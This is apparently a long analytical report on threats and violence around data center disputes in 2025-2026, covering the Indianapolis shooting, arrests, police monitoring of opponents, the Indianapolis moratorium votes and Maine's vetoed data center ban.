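Some analysts expected violence well before the shooting. In September 2025, Stratfor's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025) described "only sporadic violent plots and a few low-level attacks" on AI infrastructure and predicted that the violence would not stay at that level. In November, The Soufan Center (2025), a nonprofit that studies extremism and terrorism, warned that resistance to AI could produce "violent splinters". Making these forecasts before the shooting counts in the analysts' favor, but it may also have made them quicker to treat each new incident as confirmation.

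It isn't always clear which incidents belong to the same trend. In 2025, Tennessee authorities charged a man with an act of terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a facility of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AP's *Man who said he was upset with Musk and Trump charged* reports that his grievance was with Musk and President Trump, so the motive seems to have had little to do with AI.

A case closer to Gibson's came in December 2025, also in Indiana. Inside Towers' *Data Center Opposition Gets Ugly* (2026) reported that Amy Drake, a member of the St. Joseph County Council, said someone had "swatted" her family while she was at a meeting about a data center. Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to a person's home, and it can get people killed. The timing suggests a link to the data center dispute, but the article mentions no suspect and no message from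 the caller, so the motive is less certain than in Indianapolis, where there was at least a note.

In January, according to the same article, police arrested Anthony Hinojosa of Troy, Illinois, over a threat to shoot city officials or contractors considering a proposal from the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure. *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?*, from the energy and climate news site Heatmap, puts the arrest in February and describes the targets as a developer's employees. It also mentions a California company that sued opponents of its project in March, alleging that they had suggested assassinating people involved and had invoked Luigi Mangione. Heatmap counted Indianapolis as the third incident of the year after these two, although neither involved an act of violence.

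### Threats since the shooting

Authorities brought at least three more cases over threats between April and June. Imperial County (2026) announced one in California on 17 April, Shaw Local (2026) reported charges in Dixon, Illinois, on 28 May, and The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake City man accused of stalking person he blamed* (2026) described another in Utah in June. Together with Troy, they make four cases with a named suspect:

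| Arrest or charges | Target | Alleged threat | Legal position when reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026, Troy, Illinois | City officials or contractors | To shoot people considering a data center proposal | Anthony Hinojosa arrested |
| 17 April, El Centro, California | A local developer | Explicit threats of violence from an anonymous account in a Facebook group | Diego Joe, 22, facing a felony charge, held on $20,000 bail |
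| May, Dixon, Illinois | Tom Demmer, head of a county development association | Emails and social media posts | Harley Delander, 28, charged with three felonies: intimidation, stalking and cyberstalking |
| 16 June, Utah | A man Daniel Kasimow blamed for the Stratos data center | Text messages threatening to kill him | Kasimow, 56, charged with nine misdemeanors, including stalking |

All four cases remain allegations, as far as published reports show, and they concern threats rather than attempts to carry them out. But the evidence of motive is much better than in Indianapolis, because police have a suspect in each case and the messages in at least three. Dixon's police chief said Delander had threatened Demmer out of disdain for data centers. Shaw Local's *Dixon man's email to LCIDA's Demmer* (2026) quotes court records alleging that Delander told Demmer to resign "if you know what's good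 for you and your family".

Threats do harm even if nobody acts on them. KSL's *Threats over controversial northern Utah data center result in criminal charges* reports that the man in the Utah case spent $14,000 on security, and that Kasimow later apologized. Lee Perry, a commissioner in Box Elder County, Utah, told a local station that he and his family had received threats after he voted for a 9-gigawatt data center. Raw Story's *Red state official faces threats over project* quotes him saying, "I literally have police officers in front of my house." That project would have about 120 times the capacity of the 75-megawatt Metrobloks plan, but the shots were fired over the Metrobloks plan, so an official can't judge the danger by a project's size.

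Voting against a project doesn't necessarily protect officials from threats. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt project for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction went ahead after a settlement, according to a Newsweek article carried by the Miami Herald as *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026). Jennifer Zink resigned as the township's treasurer in May, citing death threats over the project. The messages included a wish that board members would die of Lyme disease, which is vicious but isn't a threat to act.

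Some arrests don't belong in this series. On 7 April, sheriff's deputies in Imperial County arrested a resident, Ismael Arvizu, at a data center hearing for disorderly conduct and resisting arrest, according to KPBS (2026). Someone who allegedly disrupts a public meeting is still taking part in the public argument. Counting that arrest as a step toward violence would make bad-tempered local politics look more dangerous than it is.

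### The White House plot

The most serious case that writers have connected to data centers was probably motivated by other things. In June, authorities arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack a UFC mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn with explosive drones and shoot people as they fled.

On the first day of the investigation, the mother of a 19-year-old suspect told police that her son had stockpiled weapons and joined an online group. According to prosecutors, the group complained about government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and "data centers taking up all the water in communities". *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) cites an affidavit that describes the group as "ultra-religious and anti-government" and says one suspect had recently been in contact with it.

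The Newsweek article's opening sentence went further, listing data centers among the grievances of the group accused of planning the attack. A month later, The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) included concerns about data centers' water use among the plot's motives. But the published evidence shows only that people in a group one suspect had joined or contacted had this complaint, along with several others. The alleged targets were a crowd and senior officials, not a data center or anyone who had approved one. The case does suggest that data centers have become a common enough grievance to turn up in anti-government circles that don't focus on zoning.

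### Why Indianapolis might be a bellwether

Heatmap's article, published the week of the shooting, suggested in its subheading that Indianapolis "might be a bellwether". It quoted researchers Clara Broekaert of The Soufan Center and Jordyn Abrams of George Washington University's Program on Extremism.

Broekaert had been following online talk about data centers for some time. Most of it was hostile but harmless, but since early 2024 she had seen a spike in rhetoric threatening physical action. The threats were most often of arson or sabotage, but increasingly of violence against developers' employees and politicians who supported projects. She also heard some of this language at public hearings. On this view, the shooting mattered because someone had apparently carried out the kind of violence that others had only threatened.

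Abrams described several sources of anti-tech violence, including a long history of environmental sabotage, "ecofascist" ideas on the far right, and individuals with no clear ideology. An arson attack on a Tesla factory in Germany was an example of environmental sabotage. Abrams worried that online groups could become echo chambers where violence seemed like a reasonable way to settle a dispute.

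Heatmap found some support for that worry. In a Facebook group called "Say NO to Data Centers", most comments on news of the shooting endorsed it. The top comment, with almost 640 likes, said officials "should be afraid of an educated and armed population". These commenters approved of the attack on Gibson himself, which The Week's digest didn't show anyone doing. Still, people who comment on a viral post aren't a fair sample of data center opponents.

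Even so, Broekaert's forecast was milder than the headline. She did not expect "a huge uptick in violence against people" and was more concerned about physical sabotage. So far, however, most reported cases involve threats to people. The only physical attack on a data center in The Soufan Center's July article took place in the Netherlands, where Extinction Rebellion activists threw balloons containing hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft site. Threats could outnumber sabotage in these reports because officials report threats, while a company may not disclose damage such as a cut cable.

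Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, gave Newsweek a reason for the focus on people. He described a "substitution effect" in which violence moves toward "softer, more accessible targets" as technology executives hire bodyguards and companies protect their offices. Local officials have public addresses and no security detail. This resembles Shroff's point that angry people turn on the nearest official, but Veilleux-Lepage adds that better protection for executives could put councilors in more danger.

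Local officials are clearly vulnerable, but it is harder to show that attackers target them as substitutes for chief executives. The people charged in Dixon and Utah appear to have been angry about particular projects, and nothing published suggests they would have preferred to threaten a chief executive. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that Veilleux-Lepage's framework is theoretical and isn't meant to predict how often violence will happen.

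In the same interview, Veilleux-Lepage described the opposition as a "grievance structure" rather than a movement. If so, it makes little sense to say that a movement has "turned violent". The Counter Extremism Project similarly wrote of the April attacks that "two incidents by themselves do not establish a unified movement".

By late June, Abrams was less cautious. The *Strengthen Democracy* essay argued that violence by anti-tech extremists (people who support or use violence against technology, its makers or its backers) was "accelerating", and that AI was turning this extremism into a worldview of its own. It began with three incidents: Indianapolis, the firebombing of Altman's house and the White House plot. The firebombing is the best evidence of a worldview, because the suspect allegedly wrote at length about AI. For the other two, the evidence is a three-word note and a complaint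 about water, which is too little to show a common ideology. Three incidents in about ten weeks are also too few to show that the violence was accelerating.

### Counting threats

Individual cases can't show a trend without some idea of how many disputes there were and how many threats went unreported. The Soufan Center has come closest to measuring this. From July 2025 to July 2026, it used search terms and manual collection to gather posts about data centers, mainly from X and Reddit. It found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence.

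These were a small fraction of the opposition it recorded. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, and only a small minority of threatening posts concerned councilors, planning commissions or companies. Many of the less direct threats used words like "arson" or "kill" about "a data center" or "everyone involved", without naming a place or a person.

Overall discussion of data centers, including posts that made no threats, surged in April 2026 and stayed higher afterwards. The Soufan Center reported that threats came in bursts and then died down. It published neither a monthly count of threats nor the total number of posts, so readers can't tell whether threats became a larger share of the discussion. If their share stayed the same, people would have seen more threats because more people were talking about data centers.

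The dataset also leaves out the places where some of the most worrying messages appeared. The threats that led to criminal charges included a post in a local Facebook group, emails to an official and texts to a private phone, none of which would be found by monitoring X and Reddit. But much of what The Soufan Center did collect was probably never meant seriously, so the total could be too high or too low as a measure of danger.

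The same article nevertheless describes "a spike in incidents indicating escalation in the anti-data center movement". Its examples are the Dutch balloons, Zink's resignation and the White House plot, which differ so much in method, motive and seriousness that together they are very little evidence of a trend. The Soufan Center's earlier article, *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), based its claim that online rhetoric had "materialized" in attacks on people mostly on the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing.

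That May article also cites Data Center Watch, which reported that hundreds of local opposition groups were active in 42 states by the end of 2025, with activity rising sharply in the second half of the year. The reports of swatting, threats and gunfire described here come from about seven American communities. Even if the true number were ten times as high, most groups would have had no connection to these incidents.

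The base-rate problem affects the trend as well as the total. As an invented example, suppose there are 300 disputes a quarter and somebody threatens an official in one out of 30, which makes ten threats. If reporters notice two of them in the quarter before a famous shooting and eight in the quarter after, the number of published cases quadruples while the actual number stays at ten. If the number of disputes then doubles, the number of threats doubles too, although each dispute is no more likely to lead to one.

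Attention seems to have increased after April. KPBS put the El Centro arrest alongside the shots at Gibson's door and the attack on Altman's house. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, a police intelligence center on the other side of the country, reposted the news in *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. Police may also have become quicker to make arrests over messages they would once have ignored. That would be a sensible reaction to the shooting, but it would make the figures from before and after it hard to compare.

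Threats against American officials were rising for other reasons too. According to Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*, Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, found increases in targeted attacks, assassination attempts, and threats and harassment against local and national political figures. Because this trend covers political figures in general, a councilor who receives more threats after a data center vote might also have received more that year over a school or a housing project. A survey could separate threats over data centers from the general rise by asking a random sample of local officials about every threat they had received and what each was about. It would include officials who had never gone to the police, and its results wouldn't depend on which threats journalists chose to cover.

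More officials and developers probably received threats over data centers in 2026 than in 2025, if only because there were more disputes. It is unclear whether a given dispute became more likely to lead to a threat. The evidence that violence over data centers rose is weaker, since it consists mainly of the Indianapolis shooting.

### Police interest in peaceful opponents

Uncertainty of this kind can lead police to watch everyone. Some had started doing so before anyone shot at Gibson's house.

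On 4 December 2025, the Philadelphia Police Department's Delaware Valley Intelligence Center produced a bulletin on threats to data centers. The center is one of about 80 fusion centers, which were set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to share intelligence among federal, state and local agencies. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) made the bulletin public in June.

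The bulletin said that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers in the region. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers* (2026) noted that the analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat and no specific information about a plan. Their evidence included a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centers and a blog post calling for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. More worryingly, according to the bulletin, commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a potential target, and users of an image board had talked about using explosives.

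The larger problem is that the warning signs the analysts gave police are too common to help them identify a dangerous dispute. The signs included vandalism, but also "more disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Residents of Martindale-Brightwood had been protesting and complaining about electric bills for months, as have people in nearly every other data center dispute.

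Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that the bulletin looked like an effort to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all". Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesperson, replied that such assessments keep officials informed about possible threats and don't treat lawful activity or protected speech as crimes. But the bulletin lists lawful protest as an indicator of danger, which is hard to reconcile with his reply.

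Warnings also came from outside Philadelphia. WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers. In one, a New York intelligence bureau warned that AI could lead to mass protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find that label in the federal agencies' public guides to extremism. Klippenstein reported in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* that the US Capitol Police's intelligence bureau had also warned that public anger over data centers could endanger legislators.

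Opponents of data centers have reason to be suspicious of monitoring. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of fracking. Karen Feridun, who campaigned against fracking in Pennsylvania and now runs a Facebook group against data centers, told the columnist Will Bunch that activists see the monitoring as intimidation. She said it also adds to their fear that data centers will help the government spy on people. In his Philadelphia Inquirer column, *You hate data centers*, Bunch called the opposition "remarkably nonviolent" and said he had struggled to find many examples of destruction.

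The AI industry can benefit from blurring the distinction between opponents and attackers. After the Indianapolis shooting, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, said that opponents were using "increasingly heated and false language" and that this had consequences. The more often commentators say that opposition has turned violent, the easier it becomes to justify monitoring people who have done nothing more than oppose a data center.

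Police should take threats seriously. Someone fired shots at Gibson's door, and an official who receives a death threat is entitled to an investigation. But two of the cases suggest that police can find suspects without monitoring a whole movement. In Imperial County, someone reported the Facebook post, and members of the group helped investigators identify its author. In the White House case, a suspect's mother called the police. People who think the police regard them as potential terrorists may be less willing to report threats or help investigators.

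The Counter Extremism Project recommends checking whether there is a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack, and steps toward one. Unlike a complaint about a utility bill, the threats sent repeatedly to one man in the Utah case would meet at least one of these criteria.

### Would more public say reduce the risk?

Abrams likewise wants intelligence agencies to focus on "true indicators of violent intent" and warns that wider surveillance would confirm what many opponents already believe about technology and government. The essay's main proposal, though, is to give the public more influence over AI.

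The argument starts with distrust. In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, and in a survey released in June 2026, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Abrams argues that when people think officials and technology companies are working together, and neither responds to them, a few may decide that violence is the only option left. Democratic decisions are also slow, which especially frustrates people who believe a catastrophe is close.

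Abrams therefore wants officials to respond to complaints about AI and, in the longer term, to loosen their ties to technology companies. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centers when the essay appeared, and Abrams thought these "may release some of the pressure". The Counter Extremism Project suggests the more modest steps of publishing a project's expected energy and water use, consulting the people who will live near it, and giving them a real chance to appeal.

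The Saline Township case offers some support for this argument. The local board had refused the rezoning, and construction went ahead anyway, so residents had reason to think that their vote hadn't counted. In Indianapolis, Gibson had just said he wouldn't ask for the separate council hearing that opponents wanted. But being ignored can be at most part of the explanation, because residents often lose planning disputes and almost none of them threaten anyone.

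More hearings would also do little to reassure someone who fears extinction, and a moratorium could anger people counting on the construction jobs. Officials might worry that a concession soon after a shooting would look like a reward for it, unless they can point to objections residents had raised beforehand.

New York could provide a test, because in July 2026 it became the first state to adopt a statewide moratorium on very large data centers. If Abrams is right, threats over such projects should fall there compared with states that keep approving them. Checking this would require counting threats in New York and those states, including threats that never reach the police or the news.

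## What officials in Indianapolis and Festus did next

It will take time to learn whether New York's moratorium reduces threats there. Indianapolis officials have been making decisions for the eight months since the shooting, and we can compare those decisions with what the commentators expected.

Most commentators wrote about what the shooting meant for AI companies or for the movement against data centers, and said little about the officials who had to keep voting on them. Those who blamed the opposition were the most explicit about the danger to officials. Jason Isaac of the American Energy Institute warned that campaigns against named officials could intimidate them, and amuse expected more shootings. Shroff argued that angry people turn on whichever official they can reach, which implies that councilors everywhere were at risk. Futurism and The Week discussed the shooting alongside an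 election in Festus, Missouri, where voters removed council members over a data center. They left readers to infer that officials who backed these projects would have to give in or risk being attacked at home or voted out.

If so, we would expect Indianapolis officials to have backed away from data centers after 6 April. They eventually did, but not at first, and they never withdrew approval from the project the shooter most likely had in mind.

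### Gibson and the May vote

Gibson continued to support the data center. On the evening of the shooting he said he had made "the right decision" and that the project would help the district move "from blight to opportunity", Axios reported. He had made a similar case at a community forum in January, saying "We cannot put all data centers in the same box" because some would be bad for the community and others might be good investments (Mirror Indy, 2026). After the commission's vote on 1 April, he told the Indianapolis Recorder that Metrobloks had met the city's land-use standards. He also kept his promise not to call the project down.

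On 4 May, four weeks after the shooting, the council gave the rezoning final approval. Jesse Brown, a Democrat from another district (Mirror Indy, 2026), tried to call it down, but the motion failed (WFYI, *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood*, 2026). Brown argued that no answer would make everyone happy, so the council should err on the side of holding a hearing.

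The council normally passes the commission's rezonings together, so the vote is weak evidence of how brave or enthusiastic the other councilors were. It is better evidence about Gibson, who could easily have slowed the project down and had an obvious personal reason to do so after someone shot at his house.

There was also a policy case for approval. The site was already zoned industrial, and Metrobloks said its cooling system would use far less water than the warehouses or light factories allowed there. According to WFYI, the company planned to fill the two buildings' system once and then recirculate the water, about 66,500 gallons, or roughly a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool. This case didn't address residents' complaints about noise or lead in the soil, but a councilor could have found it persuasive.

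The same night, the council passed a resolution from Brown urging the commission to pause approvals of "high-impact data centers". The vote was unanimous, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026), but the resolution was not binding. Councilors could therefore side with the protesters on future projects without forcing a pause, even as they approved the one the protesters had come to stop.

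### Security and home addresses

The council had extra security at its meeting on the day of the shooting and expected to have it at committee meetings that week. A council spokesperson told Axios that no individual councilor had asked for more.

The most direct response to the shooting came later, when Jessica McCormick, a Democratic councilor, proposed removing home addresses from the annual ethics forms on which councilors disclose where they live and work. The council's ethics committee backed her proposal 4 to 1 in late May. Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026) reported that the full council approved it in June and described the change as a response to the shooting. Business addresses and phone numbers stayed public.

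The committee debate gives the best public record of how councilors felt about their safety. Anderson (2026), in *Proposal would remove councilors’ home addresses from ethics forms after shooting*, quoted three of them:

- Frank Mascari, who cast the only vote against, called what happened to Gibson terrible but said "I'm not going to hide".
- Josh Bain said he had received death threats, swatting threats and pipe bomb threats. Anderson did not report what they were about.
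- Michael-Paul Hart pointed out that other public forms still carried the addresses.

Gibson supported the change. He told WRTV that before the shooting he had wanted constituents to know everything about him, including where he lived, but that his address was now "probably not needed". He conceded that people could still find most addresses through Google. He also said the attack had not shaken him, though WRTV wrote that it still weighed on him.

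The new rule might not have protected Gibson even if it had been in force in April. He had lived in the same house for decades, so a shooter from the neighborhood may not have needed a form to find it. But officials gave the shooting as their reason for the change, which is good evidence that it affected what they did.

### From zoning rules to a moratorium

The city first planned to regulate data centers rather than halt them. In April it released draft rules that would create a special zoning district, so that every new data center would need a rezoning and a public hearing. The commission postponed its hearings on the draft in May and June because planning staff wanted more time to consider comments and revise the text.

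These are the main votes that followed the shooting:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Decision | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 May | Council | Ask the commission for a pause, without binding it | Unanimous |
| 1 July | Commission | Send zoning rules to the council instead of imposing a moratorium | 5–3 |
| 13 July | Council committee | Recommend a moratorium | 10–3 |
| 15 July | Commission | Approve a DC Blox data center campus | 6–1 |
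| 10 August | Council | Pass a moratorium through 2027 | 23–1 |
| 19 August | Commission | Give the moratorium final approval | 6–0 |

The July rules were stricter than their critics suggested, at least for small urban sites. WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026) reported that they included a noise limit of 55 decibels, a plan for closing each site down, and a minimum of 400 feet between the main building and the property line. A square 14-acre site is only about 780 feet across, so no building on it could have met the 400-foot rule unless the city allowed exceptions. Metrobloks had just under 14 acres, which helps explain why residents had wanted the company to wait until the city had rules.

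The opponents who packed the room on 1 July still wanted a moratorium, and some reportedly shouted expletives at the commissioners after the vote. Nine days later, council president Maggie Lewis announced that she would amend the zoning proposal to impose one. The headline of Inside INdiana Business' *Indy council to pursue data center moratorium in response to community push* (2026) attributed the decision to community pressure. Lewis said officials needed more time to write zoning regulations, according to Indiana Public Media's *Data center moratorium advances for Indianapolis* (2026). Mayor Joe Hogsett endorsed the pause three days after her announcement.

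Brown thought even this was too slow. In an open letter on 14 July, he asked the commission to impose a moratorium the next day, because developers could file applications before the council voted in August. The commission approved DC Blox's project instead. The company had asked for a variance, an exception to the zoning, and Indy Politics reported that the council therefore had no say in the decision.

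The committee voted 10 to 3 for the moratorium on 13 July, with only Democrats in favor and only Republicans against, according to WRTV. On 10 August, Hart, a Republican, was the only councilor to vote no, so at least one of the committee's three opponents must have switched sides.

Gibson didn't vote against the moratorium. News reports name only Hart as an opponent and don't list the other votes. The council has 25 seats and 24 members voted, so Gibson either supported the moratorium or was the one who didn't vote. Supporting it would have been consistent with what he said in January, since the moratorium didn't affect Metrobloks.

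In *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*, McDaniel (2026) reported that Lewis said the pause would let the city assess the effects on utilities and water and bring residents together to discuss safeguards. Councilor Dan Boots called it an "important tool" while the city hired experts. Hart thought the city should set clear standards and negotiate stricter terms project by project. He predicted that developers would spend the pause preparing and would be "a lot smarter on this topic" (Blanchard, 2026), while the largely new council they faced in 2028 would know less than this one. That worry is reasonable, though councilors who spend the pause working on the rules may also learn something.

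Procedure and politics may explain why the commission changed direction after a majority had preferred rules in July. Its president, John Dillon, told members on 19 August that they couldn't amend the council's text and had to vote yes or no. They also knew that the mayor and the council, who appoint them, wanted the pause. *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (Weddle, 2026) reported that Brown had tried on 10 August to remove commissioners and had lost 7 to 17. Even a failed attempt would have reminded commissioners that they had angered part of the council. Nothing published suggests that fear of violence changed their minds.

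The commission's vote put the moratorium into effect until 31 December 2027. Indy Politics reported that staff would use the time to write standards on building size, low-frequency noise, generators, electronic waste and testing of contaminated land. Hogsett's budget package included $150,000 for research.

### Metrobloks and the tax breaks

The moratorium does not cover Metrobloks, DC Blox or the Sabey campus, which already had approval. The council had rejected an amendment spelling this out, according to Cassel (2026), in *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*. On 19 August a commissioner, Brian Murphy, therefore asked whether the ban on "permitting or allowance" could stop the three projects from getting building permits. The commission's lawyer, Chris Steinmetz, answered that for three years after a developer applies, Indiana law holds the project to the rules in force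 when the developer applied. Metrobloks applied in 2025, so on that reading its protection would run into 2028 and outlast the moratorium.

Reports differ on whether construction had begun. Blanchard wrote in August that Metrobloks "is building" the data center, while Indy Politics described all three projects as approved but not yet under construction. The Indy Politics description is more specific and fits the discussion of permits at the hearing. Metrobloks was still negotiating with the city over tax breaks.

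Those negotiations may now be harder. On 2 December, five days before the council was due to vote, DC Blox withdrew its request for $113 million in tax breaks for its $2 billion campus near Irvington. A council committee had recommended rejecting the request in November. *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks* (Fenwick, 2026) quoted Hart, who represents the area and supported the project, as seeing "no path forward on votes". DC Blox would have saved about $20.5 million and its future tenants the other $92.5 million. In return, the company would have put about $28.5 million into a community plan. It said it would keep "working with the community", but it is unclear whether the project will go ahead.

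The council had no vote on whether DC Blox could build, but it did have a vote on financial incentives for the project, and its reluctance was enough to end the company's request. Metrobloks could face similar resistance if it needs approval from the same councilors. The neighborhood could then end up with a building that residents never wanted and smaller community payments, because the larger payments Metrobloks had talked about depended on the tax abatement.

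### Festus and other elections

Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed council members peacefully in the municipal election on 7 April, the day after the shooting and too soon for the result to reflect the debate that followed. Futurism reported that half the council lost their seats, but accounts differ on how many members lost and how they had voted on the $6 billion data center deal. If only supporters of the deal lost, voters were punishing that decision. If opponents lost as well, voters had turned on the whole council, and voting against a data center might not protect officials elsewhere.

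Other officials had similar experiences that spring. Michigan Public (2026) reported that voters in Independence, also in Missouri, removed two council members who had supported a tax break for a large data center. David Batts, a Vietnam War veteran in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, told commissioners who had approved a data center near his home, "We will primary you." The article calls this a threat, and Batts carried it out in March by beating a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary. By early April, any councilor who followed the issue could have known that backing a data center might end a political career.

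The evidence from Indiana's November elections is more mixed. In *How the data center debate impacted Indiana's election* (Gerber, 2026), Tiffany Stoner, a Democrat who unseated the Republican state representative Becky Cash, said that data centers had helped her win. But winners can misjudge why they won, and 2026 was a strong year for Democrats. *Here's where Indiana candidates stand on data centers before Election Day* (Cassel, 2026) reported that most Indiana voters opposed data centers but few ranked them as their top concern. Opposition to data centers may therefore matter less in legislative races than in a district where the council has just approved one.

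Gibson could expect a fight at the polls, Black Church Coalition organizers said in April, and so could any colleague who appeared to put developers ahead of residents. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reported that by 4 December challengers were campaigning against incumbents, including Gibson, for the 2027 council election. Defeating Gibson wouldn't undo the Metrobloks rezoning, but it could show his successor that supporting such projects can lose a councilor the seat.

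The moratorium will expire about two months after that election. Whatever the motive, this timing lets incumbents campaign on having stopped new data centers without having to vote on another data center rezoning before polling day. Lewis gave a reason unrelated to the election for the length of the pause, and writing technical standards does take time.

### Fear, votes or policy?

The city stopped approving data centers in August, after the April shooting and a note that read "No Data Centers." That order of events can't prove that the shooting caused the moratorium, which also followed months of protest, a vote that enraged a packed meeting, and elections in which officials elsewhere lost their seats.

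Fear doesn't explain the councilors' votes well. They approved Metrobloks within a month and left it out of the moratorium, though it was the obvious project to stop if they wanted to appease the shooter. Perhaps some became afraid only later, or wanted to stop data centers without seeming to give in at once. No councilor quoted in coverage of these votes cited fear as a reason, but that isn't strong evidence, since few politicians would admit to it.

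Decisions by officials who had not been shot at are more useful evidence. Mirror Indy (2025) reported that by September 2025, seven months before the attack, 16 of the 25 Indianapolis councilors had said they would not support Google's proposed data center in Franklin Township, which was enough to defeat it. By mid-June 2026, a dozen Indiana counties had adopted pauses, including Boone County, whose commissioners had just voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium. Marshall and Cass counties had banned data centers in April. Louisville, Jeffersonville and Valparaiso had also adopted pauses by August. Officials in some of these places had surely heard about Gibson, but all of them had also heard from angry residents of their own, which is a simpler explanation for their decisions.

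Carlos Perkins, another Indianapolis councilor, shows how far opinion had moved before the shooting. At the January forum he warned against telling businesses that Indianapolis was "not open for business". By the start of April he and five colleagues had called for stronger safeguards and zoning standards in a statement published by the Indianapolis Recorder. He did not vote against the moratorium in August, although the head of the Indy Chamber, the local business group, had objected that it would make the city seem less open to business.

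There were also real policy concerns. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that critics thought the proposed rules failed to address health and environmental concerns, and a pause is a sensible way to fix that. But these gaps don't explain why the council's president dropped the regulatory plan nine days after the commission approved it, since the rules hadn't become any weaker in that time. Public pressure before an election probably explains the timing better, while the policy concerns explain what the city plans to do with the extra time. The two motives are hard to separate, because a councilor who listens to constituents about noise may care about both the noise and the votes.

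During a dispute over data center tax breaks in July, two people who described the mayor's thinking to Mirror Indy asked it not to name them because they feared political retaliation.

The shooting might still have had a smaller effect. It might have made one councilor more willing to support a pause, or another more determined not to seem intimidated, and a vote of 23 to 1 would not show either. Interviews with councilors after they leave office, or their emails from the days before Lewis's announcement on 10 July, could show whether any of them were thinking about the shooting at Gibson's home.

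## Maine's proposed ban on data center construction

It is easier to check whether the shooting changed any votes in Maine than in Indianapolis. Maine's House of Representatives backed a statewide moratorium on large data centers eleven days before the attack on Gibson's home and again on the day of the attack. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April, and the House failed to override the veto five days later. Several writers said in April that the bill was about to become law, and one news service wrongly called Maine the first state to impose such a halt.

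### What the bill would have done

The bill, LD 307, would have stopped towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting or approving applications for large data centers until 1 November 2027. Kantrowitz's "through November 2027" in Big Technology overstates the halt by a month. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* defines "large" as a load of 20 megawatts or more. The bill would have frozen permits more than construction, since a developer that already held every approval could still have gone ahead.

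The proposed ban defined a data center as any facility that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information and controls its environment to keep that equipment working. The definition didn't mention AI. Metrobloks presented its Indianapolis project as small, but at 75 megawatts it would have been well over Maine's limit.

The bill also ordered a study by a council, which the state's energy commissioner would have chaired. Its 13 other members would have come from state agencies, electric utilities, towns, the Wabanaki tribes' alliance, an environmental group and a labor organization. The council would have looked at other states' laws, forecast how much electricity data centers might need, and found ways to keep the costs off other customers' bills. It would also have considered developers' use of nondisclosure agreements and advised towns on negotiating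 with developers. Its report was due by 1 February 2027, which would have left nine months to write rules before the halt ended.

### The mill in Jay

The hardest argument was over exemptions. The committee that handled the bill sent the House two versions, along with a recommendation from some members to reject it. The version that lost, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have let a developer ask the state's Public Utilities Commission for an exemption. Before the law took effect, the developer would have needed control of its site and an agreement or written confirmation from the utility that power was available. It would also have had to show that it could finance the project, would pay for any grid upgrades, and wouldn't raise other customers' costs or harm local water supplies.

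Most of this argument was about the town of Jay, where a developer wanted to put a $550 million data center in a paper mill that closed in 2023. Mills wrote in her veto letter that the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). Tony McDonald, a principal in the company that owns the site, told Jay's select board in March that "the moratorium would kill this project", according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reported that the 20-megawatt limit could also restrict a data center planned for a former air force base.

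The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport, wanted time to study how data centers would affect electric bills, the grid and natural resources. She disputed much of the case for the project in Jay. *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026) reports her saying that some of the project's permits were for an earlier plan that wasn't a data center, and that the energy committee had asked for proof of its low water and energy use but never received it. She also said that town officials learned of the data center only after she had introduced her bill, while Mills wrote that the town had worked on it for two years. Both accounts could be partly right if the town spent much of that time on redeveloping the mill and the data center was a late addition.

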